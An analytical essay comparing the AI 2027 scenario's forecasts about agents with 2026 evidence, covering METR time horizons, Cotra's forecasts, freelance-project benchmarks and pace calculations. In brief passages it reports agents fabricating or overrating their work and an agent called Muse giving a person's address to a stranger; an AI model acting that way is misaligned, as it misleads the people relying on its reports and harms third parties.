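METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand copies of a model could each take one. Debugging a complicated program is a long task because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

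An agent on a long task has to keep track of its goal. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier steps and loses details, as happened to Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent. The agent also has to find mistakes it made hours earlier, which agents rarely fix once they have built on them. It should also improve as it works. A person who spends a day with an unfamiliar program is faster by the evening, but a model's training normally ends before the task starts, so an agent can carry forward only what fits in its record or notes.

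The AI Futures Project expected people to work around this weakness by splitting a day's work into smaller chunks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is less optimistic about jobs of that size. Nobody can usefully divide up an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last. Writing a simple browser game in a day involves a hundred small decisions that affect one another, so it is hard to hand over cleanly partway through. Month-long projects split more easily, and projects of several years nearly always consist of smaller milestones. The two views are compatible if a workday contains several unrelated jobs, as many do, but a single job that fills the whole day is hard to split up for an agent with a poor memory.

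### Video games

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published ten forecasts for the year in five pairs. She gave the easier forecast in each pair about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of December and the harder one about 20%. Her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), published the scores as of 13 August. Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the search for evidence.

| Area | Easier forecast (80%) | August 2026 | Harder forecast (20%) | August 2026 |
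|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not achieved |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Very close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
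| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably achieved | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The *Pokémon* forecast is the closest to the scenario's example. A player has to explore a large world, train a team of creatures and remember where to go next, which takes a child dozens of hours. Cotra allowed only a general-purpose scaffold that gave no more help than the one in the public *Claude Plays Pokemon* project. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish *Pokémon Red*, after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, the newer Claude Fable finished *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, in about 50 hours of play.

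Fifty hours is close to what a ten-year-old would need. Cotra argues that Fable learned more efficiently, because a child's brain does far more computing. She estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second and a leading model perhaps 4 × 10^11 per token. Fifty hours of a child's play would then use about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, so Fable used less computation if it needed fewer than about 450 million tokens. The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously.

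*Pokémon Red* is also a poor example of a game the model "hasn't played before". It dates from the 1990s, and models have probably read many of the online guides to it in training. Cotra picked the second *Slay the Spire*, a card game, partly because there is much less to memorise about it than about the first. One project's agents won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher, even with a scaffold built for that game. They probably had less practice than a person would get in 50 hours, but Cotra doubts that more would have made them as good as a top player.

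The scenario's remark about games was therefore fair at its deadline, the end of April 2026, when no Claude model had yet finished *Pokémon Red*. By June it was out of date for famous games. In August it still looked right for a game that a model cannot have read much about, although Cotra's forecast sets the bar at a top player's win rate, which is much harder to reach than finishing the game.

### A party and a wedding

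To organise the birthday party, an agent would have to find a date that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation, track replies, and order food, a cake and decorations that fit the budget and everyone's dietary restrictions. Cotra notes that each part seems within reach, but no clear case of an agent doing all of it had turned up. Fable's assessment was that it had probably happened without being documented, while Sol's was that it probably had not happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but called the result unclear, because an agent might manage a party if someone spent more time and money setting up the agent than a child's party would justify.

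Cotra was sure that no AI agent had planned a whole wedding. An agent would need to find a venue, go back and forth with caterers and photographers, maintain a seating plan and schedule the toasts. An agent that could do this would be worth a lot of money, and Cotra thinks she would certainly have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI. That argument is sensible for weddings, but not having heard of an AI-planned party is weaker evidence that there hasn't been one, because nobody reports on parties.

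The size of the event matters because errors add up over guests as they do over steps. If an agent gets each guest's details right 99% of the time, it is less than half as likely to produce a flawless list for 100 guests as for 20. A planner can fix most of these errors if someone notices them, but others are expensive, such as a deposit paid to the wrong venue.

Other people also slow a task down in a way that software rarely does. A caterer may take three days to reply, and the reply may change the budget for the flowers. The agent then has to resume with the right facts. Muse and Dots can keep running for that long, so the bigger obstacle is probably their judgement about other people. Muse, for example, gave Matt Robb's address to a stranger.

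### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

To find the horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them. Each model then gets six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

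p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In March 2025 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If 80% horizons are still a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly five to seven hours. A β of 0.86 fits the middle of that range and gives about a 74% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 24% on a 100-hour one.

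These chances are averages over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week may therefore get far better or far worse results than these averages.

The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, found that different ways of treating the uncertainty in the human times changed the growth rate by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

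Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Progress before 2025 therefore looks more impressive on the chart than it was. This affects the rise since March 2025 less, because all of it lies in the range where longer tasks really are harder for AI.

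Cotra's forecasts show how hard these figures are to predict. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. Of the 19 tasks estimated at over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. In March, Cotra concluded that 24 hours was far too low and guessed over 100. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it does not show which guess was better.

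### Why the horizon does not carry over to other work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when a person judged their work as a whole. The people METR timed were also new to each problem, so a 27-hour horizon is closer to what a freelancer new to the project could do in 27 hours than to three days' work by an employee who knows it well.

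Agents are weaker still when they have to use a screen. According to Epoch AI, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than its headline figures. If the gap were the same today, 27 hours of software work would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of clicking through websites. Booking a venue and ordering a cake would take longer than that. But Epoch AI reported this in February, and the gap may have narrowed since, as scores on OSWorld rose quickly over the spring and summer.

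Judgement is another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November update included more open-ended work. Models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing between two caterers is much easier than designing a research test, but a program can't check the answer to that either.

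Data on real use inside AI companies support the same conclusion. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of model ability, and they may partly reflect which jobs staff choose to hand over, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

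### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on long projects that people have paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, worth more than $140,000 in total, or almost $600 each on average. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second cartoon advertising a tree-care company.

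The automation rate is the share of projects on which people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in Anthropic's comparisons in November, about twice the rate of GPT-6 Astra.

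Some of the rise by the summer came from a better setup. Each agent got a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and checking them against the brief, and the first agent revised its work until this critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

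The critic cannot replace a person for the final check. When the Center tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are worst at operating that kind of software.

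Time horizons do not fit these projects, because an agent's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer for people. The agents cannot transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they take minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. For this mix of work, an agent's success depends more on the kind of skill a project needs than on how long it takes a person. On METR's curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about two-thirds of 11.5-hour tasks, well above even Fable 5.2's rate.

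Agents have also become more economical. The Center capped spending for Fable 5 at $150 a project. At a success rate of 15.8%, an accepted project could cost as much as $950, more than the average professional's fee. At 41.3% and the same cap, it could cost at most about $360, though a client would also have to pay someone to identify the failures.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed this test and two others and found their tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. A freelance brief comes with its files attached, while a wedding planner has to find out what the couple want, and they may disagree. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on one of the other two tests, GDPval, a set of job tasks from OpenAI, while the economic effects of AI stayed small.

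### Where the "scatterbrained employee" picture still fits

By late 2026, the comparison of agents to a scatterbrained employee no longer fit their work on well-specified software. The best public models could finish tasks that take a skilled person more than a day about half the time. In March, Cotra could already point to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. The forecast that agents would be weak at long tasks was about right for April 2026 but too pessimistic about coding by the end of the year.

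That description still fits agents doing work that requires judgement, unfamiliar software and dealing with other people. They forget instructions, overrate their output and sometimes submit fabricated work that looks real. None of the models in Hong's test met an employee's standard.

The scenario also claimed that such an employee "thrives under careful management", but the evidence for this is mixed. In February, the Epoch AI writer who tried to hand over part of the job asked Claude Opus 4.5 for an article and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but introduced others, and the writer decided it would be easier to start from scratch. Newer models may respond better, but managing an agent this closely takes up much of the time it was supposed to save.

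Managing agents works much better when a program can check each piece of their work. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reported in November that a system of about 1,000 agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can verify every step. A proof divides into many small results, and the computer rejects any that are wrong before another agent builds on them. No person has to manage that work closely, so a savvy human manager is less necessary here than the scenario forecast.

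Cotra thinks similar teams, with some agents as managers and others as workers, could go surprisingly far on large software projects, because agents will put up with far more documentation and progress-tracking than people will. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a big project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that the task list leaves out. Splitting six months of work cleanly into tasks that strangers could carry out might also take two months.

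## Whether the forecast pace was right

A pace multiplier measures how fast events are moving relative to a forecast. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as forecast, and 2 means twice as fast. Because the measure is relative, a month's delay counts for much more in a five-month forecast than in a ten-year one.

### How to work out a pace

When agents have already reached a forecast level, the simplest measure of their pace is the time the forecast allowed divided by the time they took. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by 31 August, 150 days later. *Checking in on AI-2027* dates Agent S3's score of 70% to 3 October, 183 days after publication. Progress was therefore 150/183, or 0.82, of the forecast pace, if a score from the best of ten attempts counts.

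If agents fell short of a forecast, the pace multiplier is the progress they made divided by the progress forecast for the same period. On SWE-bench Verified, the AI Futures Project forecast a rise of 13 points in 150 days, from 72% to 85%. By the deadline, the best score it recognised had risen 2.5 points, a multiplier of 0.19. By the end of 2025, after 272 days, the best score had risen 8.9 points. That is 0.033 points a day, compared with the forecast 0.087, so the multiplier was about 0.4.

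The table repeats these calculations with other reasonable choices. The "Adjusted" rows use the harsh conversion between the two versions of OSWorld, which assumes that every agent gained as much from the repairs as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

| Forecast | What counts | Forecast progress | Actual progress | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on OSWorld | Best of ten attempts | 150 days | 183 days | 0.82 |
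| 65% on OSWorld | One attempt | 150 days | 252 days | 0.60 |
| 65% on OSWorld | One attempt, adjusted | 150 days | 328 days | 0.46 |
| 80% on OSWorld | One attempt | 392 days | 382 days | 1.03 |
| 80% on OSWorld | One attempt, adjusted | 392 days | 478 days | 0.82 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | By the deadline, from 72% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 0.19 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | By the deadline, parallel attempts, from 70.3% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 0.67 |
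| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | By the end of 2025, from 72% | 13 points in 150 days | 8.9 points in 272 days | 0.38 |

A single test can therefore yield a pace of 0.46 or 0.82, and both are defensible. Short forecasts are especially sensitive because one new model can change the result. This is why the pace on SWE-bench Verified doubled between August and December.

The OSWorld rows also show that agents' progress sped up after a slow start. On the adjusted figures, agents took 150 days to go from the equivalent of 65% to the equivalent of 80%. The scenario had allowed 242 days, so they improved about 1.6 times as fast as forecast.

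The AI Futures Project instead estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions and averaged them by category. The predictions also cover revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed of research, so the numbers in the table can't be used to check its overall figures. For METR's 80% time horizon, it compared the measurements with a curve from its own forecasting model and got 1.04. Using the curve it originally published, which contained an error, it got 0.66.

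### How the verdict changed

In mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* found that scores on two benchmarks, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, were well behind the forecast. By simple proportion, OSWorld scores had risen at 0.39 times the forecast pace, and SWE-bench Verified scores at 0.73 times if the starting point was the 65% on the public leaderboard. The post suggested that the milestones might take twice as long as forecast. Stretching the whole scenario by the same factor would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029, though the post's author called this highly speculative. A co-author of AI 2027 replied, agreeing that the scores should push people towards slightly later dates but saying he or she thought a few early data points were only weak evidence.

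By October the verdict was that the predictions had come true late "by weeks, not months". That is compatible with progress at 0.82 of the forecast pace, because the deadline was so soon after publication. If that pace held for the 21 months from publication to January 2027, when the scenario becomes dramatic, events would run nearly five months late. The October post made a similar calculation and did not consider a delay of that size drastic.

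Critics in the comments estimated that progress was at least 33% slower than forecast, enough to turn a two-year forecast into a three-year one. One also doubted that a good result would prove much, because the scenario's predictions for 2025 had not seemed radical to people and even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have missed by much more over five months.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's headline estimate was that overall progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Its category averages ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the project considered a less central sign of progress.

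The measures behind the 65% figure varied a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion forecast. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had a leading company reaching that value in June, so progress on this measure was at most about half the forecast pace. AI's contribution to the speed of research was further behind, partly because the project had revised its estimate of the starting point.

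Suppose a team believes in April that AI makes research 10% faster. By December it learns that the true figure was zero in April and is 10% now. AI has improved, but measured from the original estimate it has made no progress. In a comment on the review, the AI Futures Project wrote that measuring progress this way arguably graded the forecast too harshly. The low number still reflects a real error, because the scenario's starting estimate of how much AI was helping was too high.

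In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. Some of the rise probably reflects the rapid improvement of coding agents that spring. The August update also dropped the predictions whose dates had passed, including the two test scores for mid-2025. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the August figure a poor measure of the original agent forecast's accuracy, because the figure leaves out the clearest miss.

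Kokotajlo used the August figure to predict when companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace gave mid-2027, and 60% gave early 2028. Both dates fit if the scenario reaches that point about 20 months after publication, around the start of 2027, because 20 months becomes about 27 at 75% of the pace and 33 at 60%.

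The scenario's authors also changed their forecasts as the evidence came in. They had forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, reports that their median dates moved later during 2025. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April both moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch, which had been the most conservative at the start, moved only from 2032 to 2031.

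### The speed of AI research in November 2026

The November estimate was very different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. By that estimate, Anthropic reached this level 19 months after the scenario was published, five months earlier than forecast, so the pace on this measure was about 1.3 times the scenario's (24 months divided by 19).

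The estimate is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Applying the 80% to the doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is consistent with the figure of 1.7.

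The 1.7 figure covers Anthropic's progress as a whole, while the scenario's forecast that AI would bring a 1.9-fold speedup by the end of 2026 covers only research on software methods. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI does much less to speed up, so 1.7 does not necessarily put Anthropic behind schedule. Suppose better methods and more computing power each account for half of progress, and AI speeds up only the methods. Work on methods must then run 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would be well past the scenario's 1.9.

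But the lead depends heavily on METR's central estimate. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. With 1.4 in place of 2, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of about 1.6 for work on methods. The scenario had already reached 1.5 in early 2026, so Anthropic would be some months behind. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge which end of the range is more likely.

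Other readers took the central estimate seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also placed it several months ahead of the scenario. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The result also surprised the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

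METR studied how fast one developer improves its models, mostly on tasks with clear answers. None of this measures the agents that people and companies use. A developer can speed up its research with agents that run thousands of experiments and tests, even while a personal agent still fails to fill a shopping basket correctly. Faster research should eventually produce better shopping agents, but a November figure for Anthropic's research doesn't show whether the forecast for August 2025 was right.

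Time horizons also suggest that progress was slower than forecast. In February the AI Futures Project wrote that a typical curve at the scenario's speed reached an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours, roughly a twentieth of the forecast. METR's newer tasks are harder, which may account for part of the gap. The model had been almost exactly on the curve in 2025, when the curve was less steep.

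Naam sees a larger gap in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on the scenario's curve was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reported from real tasks with its internal models, and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for September imply that OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes. The gap was widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario's curve between June and October.

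This objection is strong against reading the curve as a forecast of unsupervised office work, but weaker against the curve itself, which came from tests of well-specified software tasks. It also leaves out Anthropic, which has published less detailed data and might be ahead of its rivals. If METR is right about Anthropic, though, AI can speed up research considerably without being able to finish long, messy tasks alone, so the scenario's time horizons and research speeds don't have to arrive together.

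### The argument that the scenario got agents right

People who think that AI 2027 got agents right can put their argument in three steps:

1. The scenario made claims about agents that could have turned out false.
2. Most of those claims came true, on time or a few months late.
3. Other people who made forecasts at about the same time did worse.

If all three are true, the scenario deserves some credit for its description of agents, and its pace is a reasonable starting point for judging its later chapters, but each step of this argument has problems.

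Many of the claims for mid-2025 were already true when the scenario appeared, and several others were almost certain to come true. For example, a few funny stories would be enough to confirm the claim about bungled tasks on social media. In its review, the AI Futures Project conceded that a passage about training models to follow written rules had been an easy prediction, but it did not say the same of the agent claims.

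Getting the easy claims right still deserves some credit, because eight independent claims that are each 95% likely have only about a 66% chance of all coming true. But the claims about agents were far from independent. Nearly all of them amounted to a forecast that the products of April 2025 would improve without becoming dependable, so one correct judgement was enough to get most of them right.

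One of the scenario's riskier predictions, for late 2025, was that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, and FutureSearch notes that the company's own testers described the skill as a side effect of general improvements in coding and reasoning. The prediction was specific and much less obvious in April 2025, and it came true at most a few months late. FutureSearch also warns that a story is hard to grade, since nobody can count how many details it got right or measure how close they came.

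The descriptive claims for 2025 held up, but the two numerical ones were not met on time. For agents alone, scores improved at roughly a fifth to four-fifths of the forecast pace up to the first deadline, and OSWorld scores improved faster than forecast after that. Most of the published overall figures come from the scenario's own authors, who chose the categories and decided which predictions to drop. Their method and spreadsheet are public, and some of their choices lowered the result, but an independent grader might have weighted agents differently.

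The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo's median for the take-off was 2028, while the scenario begins it in early 2027, about 23 months after publication. Reaching that point in mid-2028 would take about 39 months, or about 0.6 times the scenario's pace. The measured pace of 0.65 was therefore too slow for the scenario's dates but close to what Kokotajlo expected. His later median helps explain slower AI progress in general, but it would not excuse a missed forecast that a test score would be reached by a specific date.

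**Other forecasts.** Commenters on the October post noted that nobody else seemed to have forecast the same two scores, so it was hard to tell whether missing by a month was good or bad. The nearest comparison is a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The table compares the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the scenario's.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Survey forecast for end of 2025 | Result recorded for 2025 | Forecast in AI 2027 |
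|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 65% by August 2025, 80% by April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 85% by August 2025 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 85% by April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.3 by April 2026 |

On OSWorld, a straight line between the scenario's two forecasts gives 72.6% for the end of December, the same as the recorded result. The exact match is luck, because Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and raised it later, and the best single attempt on the official list that year was 66%. Measured against that 66%, the survey was too low by six points and the scenario too high by almost seven. The scenario also looks good on Cybench, where agents were three points short of its April target with four months to go. The survey and the scenario were both too optimistic about software repairs.

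The survey is an imperfect comparison for AI 2027. Its respondents answered a few months before the scenario appeared, when scores were lower, and some probably saw the jump to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified only after the survey opened. Their outlook was also much the same as the scenario's, with half expecting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey is therefore a good test of whether AI 2027 was unusually accurate among forecasts by people who expected fast progress. On test scores, the two were about equally accurate.

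Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider range of people over 18 months. The slowest came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too slow. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Todd found that several of his own forecasts were also too slow, although he had argued for fast progress.

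Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but part of that judgement relies on the AI 2027 team's own 70% to 90% figure, so it is not independent confirmation. Revenue offers an independent comparison: AI 2027 forecast $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year. By this measure even an aggressive scenario was too slow, but that revenue comes from much more than agents.

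These comparisons support the claim that AI 2027 was more accurate than most forecasts of AI's general progress. They provide much less evidence about personal agents, because Todd's measures mainly cover mathematics, coding, revenue and work. Survey respondents were not asked to forecast how many people would let an agent buy their groceries. Marcus was as accurate as AI 2027 about personal agents in 2025.

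Company leaders did worse on agents than on AI in general. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. Only one of the five forecasts the Ledger had settled by August had come true, but it collects the most prominent predictions, so its sample leans towards the boldest. Todd found leaders only a little too optimistic, and suggests that when they promise something in six months, it will take six to 18. By the same proportion, Altman's forecast for the end of 2025 could come true as late as the end of 2027.
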